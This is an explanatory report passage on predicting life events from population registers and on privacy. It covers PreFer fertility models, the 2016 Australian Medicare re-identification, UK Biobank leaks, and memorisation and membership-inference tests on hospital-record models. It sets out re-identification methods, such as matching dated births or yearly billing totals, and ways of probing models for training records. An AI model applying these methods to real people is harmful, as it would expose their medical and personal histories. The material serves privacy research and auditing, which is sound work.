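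The other team, led from Princeton, wrote the records out as text. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls each text a "book of life", a phrase from a 1946 article on record linkage. The team wanted to keep the information that is lost when researchers reduce a person's records to one row of a table. The organisers' ready-made table, for example, gave a person's household type at the end of 2019 and 2020 but left out the earlier history of who had lived with whom.

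The team's software turns each register entry into text. An entry in the household file might become a sentence saying that Johan lived with Mary and Anne, as a parent in an unmarried couple, from January 2019 to May 2020. The researcher chooses which files to include, which other people to mention and how to phrase the entries. One person's book can also contain the books of housemates, and could contain those of colleagues or neighbours, so a leak of it could expose several other people. The team produced over 100 million books for four million people, in different versions of about three pages each.

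It then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, on books of life to create Cruijff. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cruijff beat a simple demographic benchmark using the books alone. It improved when the team added a phrase to each person's book giving the probability calculated by a tree-based model. The version with this phrase also scored 0.57 in PreFer. The team attributes this version's performance mainly to the added probability, so the score is a poor measure of what the language model learned from the life histories.

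Neither result is conclusive about such models. The secure environment limited the team's computing time and kept the books to about 1,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 is also far weaker than the open models available in late 2026.

Still, the PreFer results count against a broad reading of Savcisens and colleagues' claim that life2vec far outperforms existing methods. The researchers did not compare life2vec with a tree-based model, and in PreFer a similar transformer did slightly worse than a tree-based model that used about 100 hand-picked variables. The better type of model may differ between births and deaths, and PreFer had no hospital records, so training a tree-based model on the Danish data would be a better test.

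### Chance in conception and pregnancy

Two couples of the same age with the same plans can have different outcomes because, by chance, one conceives in the first month and the other after three years. Sivak and colleagues simulated this randomness to estimate the highest F1 score any model could reach.

The researchers created an artificial population from the ages, partnership status and plans of 1,231 women in the survey. Simulated people who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. The program randomly assigned each of them a level of fertility and an age of sterility, based on published distributions, then drew at random whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Partnered people who did not want a child had one only if contraception failed, and people without partners had none. The researchers then trained a logistic regression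 on age, partnership and plans, which were the only systematic causes of births in the simulation, and measured its F1 on other simulated people.

The ceiling on prediction depends on the share of births that result from failed contraception. If that share is 1 percent, the ceiling is 0.96 for the register data and 0.94 for the survey. If it is 17 percent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings fall to 0.88 and 0.86.

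The best register model is 0.41 short of a perfect score, and this kind of chance explains between 0.04 and 0.12 of that. The rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance. The real ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, because in the simulation people never change their plans and their partner is always available, while real couples also separate, lose jobs and fall ill. However, medical or genetic data might explain some of the differences in fertility that are random in the simulation.

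The models also tended to fail on the same people. The top five register models all missed the same 21 percent of new parents. The winner missed 36 percent, so more than half of its misses were shared by all four others. Combining the models did not help. Some of this overlap was to be expected, because several teams used the same ready-made table and Cruijff relied on a tree-based model. But the overlap also suggests that the registers contained little sign of these births.

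Part of the difficulty was predicting births years ahead. The winner's recall was highest for births in early 2021, when the pregnancies had begun before the records ended, and it fell over the following three years. A flaw in the data may have slightly raised recall for the early births. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples partly through children they have later, so a household record for 2020 could contain information about a birth in early 2021. This could have affected at most 4 percent of the births in the test, and leaving them out lowered the winning score only from 0.59 to 0.58.

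### How much accuracy more people add

To measure the value of the registers' size, Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on smaller samples. With about as many people as in the survey, its F1 was 0.50. It improved very little beyond about 100,000 people, roughly 2.5 percent of the full training set, so for this type of model a sample of that size removed most of the learning error that more data could remove. A shorter account, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026), concludes that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy.

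One experiment gives slight evidence for the opposite conclusion. The organisers added the register model's predictions to the survey model, which raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68. When they restricted the register model to variables also in the survey, training it on 500,000 people gave no improvement, but training it on about four million raised the score to 0.65. The test group was so small that a difference of 0.02 amounts to about two people.

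The Swedish study of moves between municipalities found a similar limit. Stark and colleagues had records of 6.99 million people but trained their models on one million, because performance had stopped improving before 500,000. They scored the models by average precision over all possible cut-offs, on which random guessing would score 0.136. One neural network scored 0.348 with only a person's starting profile and 0.429 with the yearly events added. A logistic regression that used only word frequencies scored 0.409, and the best language model scored 0.467. The team did not tune the models and updated only parts of the larger ones, so the language models' advantage could be larger with more effort.

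*LifeSentence* used training data from far fewer people, about 52,000 members of a German panel survey, but started from a language model with 24 billion parameters. Given part of a life history, it predicted the type of the next event correctly in 61.6 percent of cases, compared with 58.2 percent for a tree-based model. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for the tree-based model. This large gain in timing suggests that general knowledge from a language model's earlier training can partly make up for a smaller sample of people.

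However, the task was easier than PreFer's in some ways. There were only 20 types of event, and some follow almost automatically, such as the end of military service after its start. The researchers also entered a retirement at 67 for anyone without an earlier pension record, which a model can learn as a rule. The model predicts which event comes next, whereas the task in PreFer was to predict whether an event would happen within a fixed period. The German result therefore does not show that births have become easier to predict.

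Once a dataset covers enough people, the kind of information it contains seems to matter more than the number of people. The questions about plans for children are the clearest example. Predicting death is another, although the studies measure different things. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) used core social and demographic facts to predict how long individuals lived, and its best model explained about 1 percent of the variation. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. life2vec, which had detailed work and hospital histories, was much more successful at ranking people by their risk of dying within four years.

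The flat learning curve is a privacy argument for training on a sample. If 100,000 people are enough, an agency could leave millions of others out of the training data, and the model could not memorise records it never processed. However, a sample would contain few members of small minorities, and an overall F1 might not reveal worse predictions for them. Training on a sample of people also does not always limit the data to those people's records. PreFer teams could use the 2020 records of all residents, including those in the test set, to calculate facts such as whether someone's sister had recently had a baby. One team built several hundred variables from data on neighbours, relatives and colleagues, and its score of 0.57 was no better than that of the two sequence models.

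A model can also make predictions about people left out of its training data. An agency can apply a model trained on 100,000 people to every resident whose records it holds.

### Keeping predictions inside the secure environment

The Dutch rules deal with this second problem by controlling the output. PreFer's *For general audience and media* explains that the ban on exporting individual records also covers predictions, so a model's estimate of one person's chance of having a child cannot leave the system. Verhagen and colleagues add that Dutch law prohibits using such register-based methods to inform real high-stakes decisions.

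Because of the rule, Sivak and colleagues could publish a chart of the models' errors for each person in the survey test group but not for people in the registers. They also had to widen two bars in another chart so that each represented at least ten people. The survey data had looser technical protection, even though the questions were more personal. Teams could analyse the data on their own computers after signing a data agreement. However, participants had chosen to answer the questions, and the organisers linked their answers to the registers only with consent.

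An export ban cannot stop another organisation from using the same methods on its own files. PreFer considers the risk of companies using the models to target people "exceedingly small", because accurate predictions would require thousands of variables, including values and preferences that are hard to collect without people noticing. The results support only part of this argument. Stated plans were the most useful information, and a company would normally have to ask for them. But the winning register model used only about 100 variables, and the demographic baseline had an AUC of 0.79 with five basic facts, most of which many employers already have about their staff. An employer that used them to guess who was about to become a parent would often be wrong, because about half of the people the baseline flagged had no child in the next three years.

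## The Australian Medicare release: identifying people from dated events

In August 2016 the Australian Department of Health published the medical bills of about one in ten Australians online, with codes in place of names. Within six weeks, three researchers had worked out the doctors' ID numbers from their codes, and the department took the files down. The same researchers later used news stories and Wikipedia pages to match seven patient records to named people, and judged three or four of the matches likely correct. Register models learn from the same kind of data, a dated list of events for each person, so the case is a useful test of how much someone must know to find a particular person in it.

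### What the department published

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, pays for visits to doctors, and a separate scheme subsidises prescriptions. The files covered almost every Medicare service that the sampled patients received from 1984 to 2014 and almost every subsidised prescription from 2003 to 2014. *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018), the Australian privacy regulator's investigation report, puts the total at about 3 billion lines on 2.5 million people. The three researchers, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, put the number of people at 2.9 million in *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017).

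Each line gave the date, the price and a code for the service or medicine. Some codes reveal very little, such as the one for an ordinary visit to a family doctor, which occurs millions of times. Others stand for medicines that only HIV patients take. The department hoped that medical researchers would use the data, and it took several steps to protect the patients:

| Protection | What remained |
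|---|---|
| Codes replaced patient and doctor numbers | All of a patient's bills carried the same code |
| Year of birth replaced date of birth | Year of birth and sex |
| Four regions replaced the states and territories | Region of the patient and of the doctor |
| Dates moved by up to 14 days | The exact number of days between a patient's events |
| Very rare services and patients over 100 removed | Long histories of ordinary events |

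The department chose the date shift in the fourth row at random for each patient and applied it to all of that patient's dates. This preserved the intervals between events, which kept the data useful for studying the course of an illness but also let someone who knew the dates of two operations search for the interval between them.

The department had borrowed these methods from an older release of prescription data, whose coding dated from the mid-1990s. Only approved research organisations could get the older data, and fewer than 20 did so in 2016. People downloaded the new files about 1,500 times in the month they were online. According to OAIC, the department relied on an earlier review of the prescription release and sought no other outside advice on its methods. It could not produce a formal record of the decision to publish.

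### How the doctors' codes failed

The department had calculated each doctor's code from the doctor's real number by a predictable method and published a description of it. Anyone who guessed the remaining details could reverse the calculation. Culnane and colleagues did so and reported the flaw on 8 September 2016, and the department withdrew the files the same day. The researchers later learned that people on Twitter had discussed the flaw weeks before. Giving each doctor a randomly chosen number instead would have been safe.

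Patients, pharmacies and insurers know doctors' real numbers, so the flaw exposed what individual doctors did and charged. Nobody had decoded the patients' numbers by the time of the regulator's report, and those numbers would have been meaningless outside one government agency, but patients could be found without them.

### Matching patients to public facts

Vanessa Teague, one of the three researchers, first searched for herself. The files contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in both 2006 and 2011, as she had, and 23 of those were in her home state. None had given birth close enough to the dates she did, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, the kind of facts found in a short Wikipedia biography would have singled out her record.

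The team then counted the mothers with a unique combination of birth year and dates of childbirth. It treated two women as indistinguishable if they were born in the same year and their corresponding deliveries were no more than four weeks apart, because the department's shifts could move two events on the same day up to four weeks apart. More than 55,000 mothers were unique. Shifts of up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 unique, and shifts of up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000. These figures are probably too low for mothers of two or more children, because the test did not use the exact intervals between deliveries, which the department had preserved.

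Culnane and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find real people in the release by using published facts about well-known Australians, including the birthdays of politicians' children and the injuries of professional footballers. They ran 43 searches and found seven unique matches. A 10 percent sample should contain about four of 43 people, so some of the seven were probably other people who happened to fit the same facts.

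The team checked for such coincidences with another public dataset, which gave how often doctors across Australia had billed for each service, by month, state and ten-year age group. One false match was between a senator who had spoken of having tuberculosis and a man of the right age in the sample who had taken the test for it. The match had looked convincing because the disease is rare in Australia, but the counts showed four such tests for men of about that age in South Australia at about that time. For three of the seven remaining matches, the counts gave upper limits on the chance of error of between two thirds and nine tenths. For a fourth, a newspaper had described the patient as the oldest person in the state to have the operation, which made the match much more certain.

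Companies could do this on a larger scale. A health insurer could add up each customer's bills for a year and look for the same total in the public files. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique total of Medicare benefits for that year. With several years of totals, almost everyone was unique. A unique match would give the insurer decades of a customer's medical history, and the customer might never find out. Neither the paper nor the regulator reported that anyone had done this, but withdrawing the files could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

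### The privacy commissioner's ruling

In March 2018 the commissioner found that the department had broken the Privacy Act in handling doctors' data, because doctors were "reasonably identifiable" once someone had reversed their codes. The department had also failed to prepare the dataset as a whole with adequate care. It gave a legally enforceable undertaking to improve, which closed the investigation.

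The commissioner reached the opposite conclusion about the patients, accepting that the researchers had probably identified a few people but considering the risk to any given patient extremely low. The commissioner reasoned that an outsider would need to know either something unusual about a patient's life or the patient's medical history in great detail. Even then, the outsider could rarely be sure of a match, because nine in ten Australians were not in the sample and one of them might fit equally well.

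The first reason is hard to reconcile with the count of mothers. Having two children is not unusual, and relatives, colleagues and many online acquaintances know the children's birthdays. The second reason is better, and the false match with the senator supports it, but the national counts could confirm some matches. Culnane and colleagues found 4,919 services in the sample that were the only one of their kind in the national counts for their month, state and age group, with none in the months before or after. Anyone who knew one of those patients could have been certain of the match.

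The Australian government had proposed making it a crime to re-identify published government data, starting from the day it announced the plan in September 2016. The bill had not passed when the paper appeared. The researchers objected that it would deter people from looking for flaws and reporting them, while an insurer could match records in a way that complied with the bill's wording.

### Why a few events are enough

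A record is unique if no other record in the dataset has the same values for a chosen set of facts. A person's anonymity set is the group of records that match everything an outsider knows about that person, so a unique record has an anonymity set of one. To identify someone from a unique record, the outsider must also know the facts, know whose they are, and have access to data that include the person.

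k-anonymity turns this into a rule for releasing data. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its values for the potentially identifying facts with at least k − 1 other records. With k = 5, for example, anyone who knows a person's sex, birth year and town will find at least five candidates. The American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who developed the idea, had shown the need for it by buying the electoral roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and using it to find the state governor's medical record.

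k-anonymity works for a table with a few columns but is much harder to apply to life histories. The data holder has to decide in advance which facts an outsider might know, and in a life history that could be any event. To be safe, every history would have to be identical to at least k − 1 others, which would leave little to study. k-anonymity also doesn't hide a diagnosis that everyone in a matching group shares.

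The categories that life2vec used show how quickly the groups shrink. Savcisens and colleagues list 97 municipalities, 45 birth years, 12 birth months and 2 sexes, which makes

97 × 45 × 12 × 2 = 104,760 combinations.

If the 3,252,086 people in the dataset were spread evenly, about 31 would share each combination of sex, birth month and municipality. Adding the 359 occupations gives about 37.6 million combinations, or nearly 12 for every person. Someone who knew those first three facts about the invented Jonas would therefore have about 31 candidates, and probably very few after learning that he was a barber.

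These figures are averages, and real populations are uneven, so they don't measure how many people are unique. Each municipality has 1,080 combinations of birth month, birth year and sex. A municipality with 300,000 people in the dataset would have about 278 people per combination on average, while a municipality with 1,000 would have fewer than one. Occupations also vary in size, so a nurse in a large city is much harder to identify than a barber on a small island.

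Dated events shrink the groups further. If N people are in a dataset and a fraction p₁ of them share the first fact, p₂ the second, and so on, the expected number who share all m facts by chance is

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

provided that the facts are unrelated. With life2vec's 3.25 million people and four facts that are each true of one person in 50, the result is about 0.5. None of the four facts needs to be rare. Real facts are often related, since people who change jobs also tend to move, so the true number would be higher, but a fifth or sixth fact would bring it down again. A date makes an ordinary fact much more distinctive, because many people have broken a leg but few did so in one particular week.

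Studies of other records found the same pattern. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues examined 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. Four points, each an hour and the location of the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. In a later study of credit card records, which Culnane and colleagues cite, four purchases singled out 90 percent of people even without the prices. When the researchers blurred the dates by 15 days, ten purchases still singled out 80 percent.

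Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, examined the argument that a sample protects people because no one can be sure of a match. The Australian commissioner had relied on this argument a year earlier. Their statistical model uses a sample to estimate how likely a unique match is to be unique in the whole population. By their estimate, 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98 percent of Americans correctly in any dataset. Few acquaintances know 15 such facts about someone, although a data broker might. The result weakens the commissioner's argument, but it does not help an outsider find someone whom the sample leaves out.

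### Records kept in a secure environment

A strong objection is that no statistical office publishes its registers in this way. Researchers analyse Danish and Dutch records inside closed systems, under contracts that forbid them to try to identify anyone. An insurer or a curious neighbour without access to the data cannot match records to people. Australia in effect accepted this objection. After the withdrawal, the department supplied linkable data only to approved research organisations under formal agreements.

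The protection then depends on the approved users, who could recognise the record of a neighbour or former partner on the screen and learn its contents without exporting anything. A search for one person can also look much like ordinary research, such as a study of a rare operation. The registers are in one respect more exposed than the Australian files. They cover everyone, so a unique match is correct as long as the facts and the records are accurate. Culnane and colleagues estimated that their searches would have produced 30 or 40 very confident identifications in data on the whole population, instead of three or four in the sample. Giving researchers a random sample would therefore protect most people, and the Dutch results on births suggest that it need not reduce accuracy much.

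Exported results can also help an outsider identify people. The Australian table of national billing counts contained no individual records, but its many counts of one helped the team confirm or reject matches in the other dataset. The Danish minimum of three or five people per cell would have hidden those counts. A trained model, if exported, may also reveal training records.

### Exposures at UK Biobank

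Recent events at UK Biobank show how approved access can fail. This British research database holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. They agreed to take part, unlike people in a population register, but in both cases researchers work with pseudonymised records under contract.

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own computers. Some of them later published their computer code, as journals often require, and accidentally included participants' data. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an April 2026 editorial by Rocher and Morley, reports that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people.

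The Guardian revealed the exposure in March 2026. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter, as a test, used one volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find her hospital diagnoses. The Melbourne team had used the same kind of facts ten years earlier.

Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, confirmed in a letter to participants that researchers had posted data by mistake, and said UK Biobank first detected this in 2022. He denied that the match showed a failure, because the volunteer had supplied the facts herself, and he knew of no participant whom anyone had identified against their will. The test harmed nobody, and one success is little evidence of how often such a search would work. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but a relative or colleague may know the same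 two facts and would not need to ask her for them.

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank then found two more listings. It traced all three to approved projects at Chinese hospitals, according to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). In one case, a postgraduate student not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although the committee had limited means of verifying what happened.

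By then UK Biobank had replaced most downloads with a secure platform. Since 2024 it had required nearly all researchers to work there, and its rules barred them from taking out records of individual participants. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked whether the files contained only results.

The listed data had no names or addresses. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reports a minister saying that they could include sex, month and year of birth, and lifestyle habits. *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, quotes UK Biobank's own list, which also includes the date a participant attended an assessment centre. The oversight committee's chair wrote that researchers receive no indirectly identifying information, and gave a rare occupation as an example of what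 UK Biobank removes. This view of what identifies people is too narrow, because someone who drove a parent to the assessment centre may remember the date, and that date and the parent's month of birth could together leave very few candidates.

UK Biobank apologised for being too slow to police researchers' use of the data, and closed the platform until it could check every export. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), the closure lasted about half a year. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform satisfactory and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval to readmit researchers in stages.

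Denmark has the check that was missing here. Software scans every exported file, so a copied table of half a million people would be much harder to get out of Statistics Denmark's system. UK Biobank expects export checks to make a repeat impossible, which is plausible for bulk copying. But the checks would not stop someone from reading records through a borrowed login, and they do nothing about copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. The committee wants UK Biobank to have those copies deleted and to audit the deletions. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more broadly from the incident that approving researchers in advance is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long as they hold the data.

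The exposures did harm participants, in that their records reached people who had no right to them. Re-identification has so far been shown only in tests. The oversight committee found a lack of hard evidence on how likely re-identification is, and recommended commissioning research with other data holders.

### What coarser data would cost

A statistical office could also make the records themselves less distinctive by giving months instead of days, or broad occupational groups instead of 359 occupation codes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy a model loses and how much privacy people gain.

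When Savcisens and colleagues removed occupation, industry, sector and employment status from life2vec's input data but kept the hospital records, the vocabulary fell by about half, to 1,034 tokens, and the predictions of death became only a little worse. Grouping similar occupations would presumably reduce accuracy less than removing them all. Either change would do more harm to a model without hospital records or to research on occupations themselves.

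The team did not test coarser dates. Most labour events in its data already fall on the last day of a month, so rounding to months would mainly affect hospital records. The random shifts of up to five days in the training data suggest that the exact day matters little for predicting death over four years. The simple neural network, which used only yearly token counts, ranked people almost as well as life2vec, which suggests that a model can predict death fairly well without exact dates. The gap between the two models does not measure the value of exact dates, because the models also differ in design.

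Culnane and colleagues point out that an error of three months in the dates would seriously distort many studies of pregnancy and childbirth, yet still leave more than 9,000 mothers unique in the Australian sample. The annual billing totals showed that yearly data are not safe either. A person's yearly counts of jobs, diagnoses and hospital visits over eight years could be just as distinctive. Coarser data make a search harder and a match less certain, which helps protect people from a colleague who knows two or three facts about them, but much less from an organisation that already holds years of its own records on them.

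## Do trained models reveal records? Tests on EHRMamba2 and Delphi-2M

Someone who obtains a trained model may be able to recover some of the records it was trained on from its predictions. Researchers have tried this on models of hospital records and found only weak traces of individual patients. No published study appears to have tried it on a model trained on a national population register, so any estimate for life2vec must rely on the hospital results and on what its developers have reported about its training.

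### Inference, memorisation and membership

Suppose an outsider enters part of the history of Jonas, an invented person, into a model, and the model correctly predicts that he has a diagnosis of alcohol dependence. The model may have learned that this diagnosis is common among people with similar injuries and job losses. It would then make the same prediction for any man with the same history, even if Jonas's record had never been in the training data. Or it may have memorised Jonas's own record, in which case the prediction would disappear if the developers retrained the model without him.

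In membership inference, by contrast, the outsider already has all or most of the record. They enter it into the model and check whether the model's predictions for it are unusually confident, which would suggest that the record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive information if, for example, everyone in the training data was a patient at an addiction clinic.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) use tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between inference and memorisation. A model should predict the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record included tuberculosis.

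The difference may matter little to the patient, since an employer can misuse a correct guess as easily as a leaked record. But it greatly affects which safeguards work. Removing Jonas from the training data would stop the model from memorising his record but would barely change what it could infer about him.

The clearest way to detect memorisation is to compare people in the training data with similar people the developers left out. A model that has learned only general patterns should do equally well on both groups. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) shows that a simple audit can greatly overestimate leakage when the groups differ, because the attack may detect that difference rather than anything the model has stored. For this reason, recent immigrants would be a poor comparison group for a register model.

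### The six tests on EHRMamba2

EHRMamba2 continues a patient's hospital record one code at a time. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database open to outside researchers, so Tonekaboni and colleagues could compare its output with real training records. They tested it as an ordinary user would, by entering the start of a record and examining what the model generated.

In the first test, the model continued the records of 3,000 training patients, and the team measured how far 100 generated codes were from the real ones. The measure accounted for medical meaning and timing, so replacing one antibiotic with another counted as a smaller error than replacing it with a painkiller. The continuations were closer to the real records when the team entered more of each record. But the best matches were short records of common laboratory tests, mostly with normal results. The model also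 produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the data. Overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to harm, because a correctly reproduced blood test reveals much less than a single HIV diagnosis.

The second test looked for such diagnoses directly. The researchers removed any code directly related to the sensitive condition from the start of the record, then had the model continue it many times. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30 percent of the continuations. With demographic information alone, which for this model means age, it flagged nobody. With the first 50 codes of a record, the results were:

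| Sensitive diagnosis | Share of patients with it | AUC, age only | AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Recall was low, partly because the cut-off was strict. Even in the mental health group, the model missed almost nine in ten patients with a diagnosis. But it was often right about the few people it flagged, with a precision of 72 percent, about twelve times the base rate.

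These numbers do not show that the model memorised any patient's record. A model that had learned general medical patterns without storing records could produce the same table, and the test did not compare training patients with patients outside the training data. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider this a reasonable inference because such counts are common in people with HIV.

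The researchers were more concerned about a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls and gone home soon afterwards. The model generated alcohol abuse in 31 percent of the continuations, although the researchers saw no relevant clue in the record. The falls were arguably a clue, since heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls, and 31 percent is only just above the cut-off.

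### Telling memorisation from inference

To investigate flagged patients, the team changed a personal detail and ran the model again. The model probably recognised the individual if a small change in age makes the sensitive diagnosis disappear, but is probably using a general pattern if the prediction stays much the same. In two examples, the model correctly predicted hepatitis C for one patient and alcohol abuse for another, and both predictions held at nearby ages. The predicted chance of alcohol abuse fell for older people, as one would expect from a pattern in the population.

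Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the method on a toy model built to produce the rare digit 9 whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit reduced the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100 percent to about 2.5 percent, so the method can detect memorisation that depends on the detail being changed. It could miss memorisation of a patient's record if an unusual operation triggers it, because the operation stays in the record when the age changes. It could also mistake the effect of a real age limit, such as the starting age of a screening programme, for memorisation.

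Another test of small groups involved entering a patient's age with a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, produced worrying results. But both already reveal a substance or mental health problem, so the model could predict a related diagnosis without having memorized the patient's record. Among patients over 85, who make up about 5 percent of the database, the model flagged nobody in any category.

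Two further tests examined embeddings and membership. In the first, a separate classifier tried to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings of partial records. Its AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57 and did not improve reliably when the researchers trained it on more patients. This is less reassuring than it seems, because EHRMamba2's own AUC was above 0.7 for the same groups of diagnoses when it generated continuations from 50 codes. The classifier evidently failed to extract information that the model could use, and a better one might have found more.

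To test membership inference, the researchers scored 10,000 samples from the training and test patients by how unlikely their least expected codes were under the model. The test used up to 1,024 tokens of each record, enough of a patient's hospital history that an outsider who had it would have little left to learn. Even so, training patients scored only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant.

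None of the six tests produced a clear case of a model memorising a patient. But the tests covered only attacks the researchers chose, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

### Planting secrets to measure memorisation

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) addressed the main weakness of these tests by adding a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge and other general patterns can't predict a random label, so a model that does better than chance must have stored something about individual patients. Privacy researchers call such planted items canaries.

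The team trained its model on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it at several stages:

| Version tested | AUC, training patients | AUC, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Best predictions on other patients | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The model had memorised only a very small amount. An AUC of 0.549 is far too low for an outsider to work out which label a particular patient had. The test itself works, because it detected nearly perfect memorisation in a model that had been made to memorise (last row).

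The other tests showed no reliable leak. When given a long stretch of a record, the model reconstructed the next 100 tokens slightly better for training patients than for others, by at most 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also gave the model just enough of a record to make it unique in the training data, then checked whether the model would generate a diagnosis of depression. Among patients with depression, it did so in 16.4 percent of continuations for those in the training data and 16.8 percent for those outside it. Among patients without depression, the rates were 11 and 12 percent, respectively. The model had therefore learned some general signs of depression, but being in the training data made no detectable difference.

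Stibbe and colleagues point out that the short prompts limit what this test can rule out, and that a depression code may appear in a record after the point where the model's continuation stopped. The canary test also required a separate model, so it measures memorisation in the original model only indirectly.

### What the hospital results imply for register models

Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of ordinary language models in which memorisation grew with model size, the number of copies of a text and prompt length. In one study, removing duplicates from the training data reduced the output of memorised text about tenfold.

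By this standard, life2vec's pretraining looks fairly safe, because its 30 rounds used only 900,000 sequences from a training set of 2.28 million people. If each round was an independent random draw, about 67 percent of people were never drawn, 27 percent were drawn once and 6 percent were drawn more than once. Stibbe and colleagues' model had processed about 300 sequences per patient when it made its best predictions, yet it memorised very little. This comparison is an inference from the training settings, not a test of life2vec.

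Fine-tuning may have been riskier, because Savcisens and colleagues sampled people who died and survivors equally often. If at most 5 percent of people died, each person who died was at least 19 times as likely to be drawn as each survivor. Training may therefore have repeated the records of the dead many times, though the number of repetitions also depends on how long fine-tuning lasted. The researchers kept nearly all token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, which left fewer parameters to store details, but the network's other layers could still change.

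The number of model parameters per person also gives a rough idea of how much a model could memorize. A model with only a few parameters per person cannot store everyone's history, but one with thousands could store much more.

| Model | Parameters | People in the training data | Parameters per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 8.4 million | 2.28 million | about 4 |
| Hospital model of Stibbe and colleagues | 49.5 million | 228,508 | about 217 |
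| Cruijff | 8 billion | up to 4 million | at least 2,000 |
| LifeSentence | 24 billion | about 52,000 | about 460,000 |

The last two models learned general language before being fine-tuned on life histories, so much of their capacity serves other purposes. Capacity to memorise also doesn't prove that a model has memorised records. Still, the trend towards large language models and smaller groups of people increases the risk. Nemecek and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which membership inference barely beat guessing when the training data were very large, while models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets remained vulnerable. The version of life2vec that predicted personality learned from fewer than 10,000 survey members, so it deserves more concern than the version pretrained on millions.

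Events can also repeat in the Dutch data because a life sequence or book of life can include events from the lives of relatives or housemates. If Jonas lives with a partner and two adult children, his unemployment could appear in four histories. A count of how often the program drew Jonas's own record would miss the appearances in the other three.

An outsider would also need different attacks for different models. life2vec fills gaps in a record and outputs a probability of death, but it does not generate later life events. Someone with the pretrained model could hide one diagnosis in Jonas's record and use the model to predict the most likely replacement. The continuation tests used on EHRMamba2 would better suit a generative model such as LifeSentence.

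### Membership when everyone is in the register

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference is usually a weak threat. They reason that a person's inclusion is already known if the training data cover a whole population, and that a matching record may belong to someone else if the data cover only a sample. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) makes the same argument, using the example of a woman who wants to know whether her neighbour's data were used to train a model.

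Even a technically successful attack can be wrong about most people it names. Jebreel and colleagues measure its precision as

precision = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where p is the share of people who were in the training data, TPR is the share of them whom the attack detects, and FPR is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly accuses of being in the data. Suppose that an attack has a TPR of 10 percent and an FPR of 1 percent. If one person in ten was in the training data, its precision is only 53 percent.

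For life2vec, p is about 70 percent, the share of eligible people in the training set, which would give the same attack a precision of 96 percent. But Savcisens and colleagues divided people completely at random, so a correct answer would reveal only the result of that draw, not an illness or a reason for being selected.

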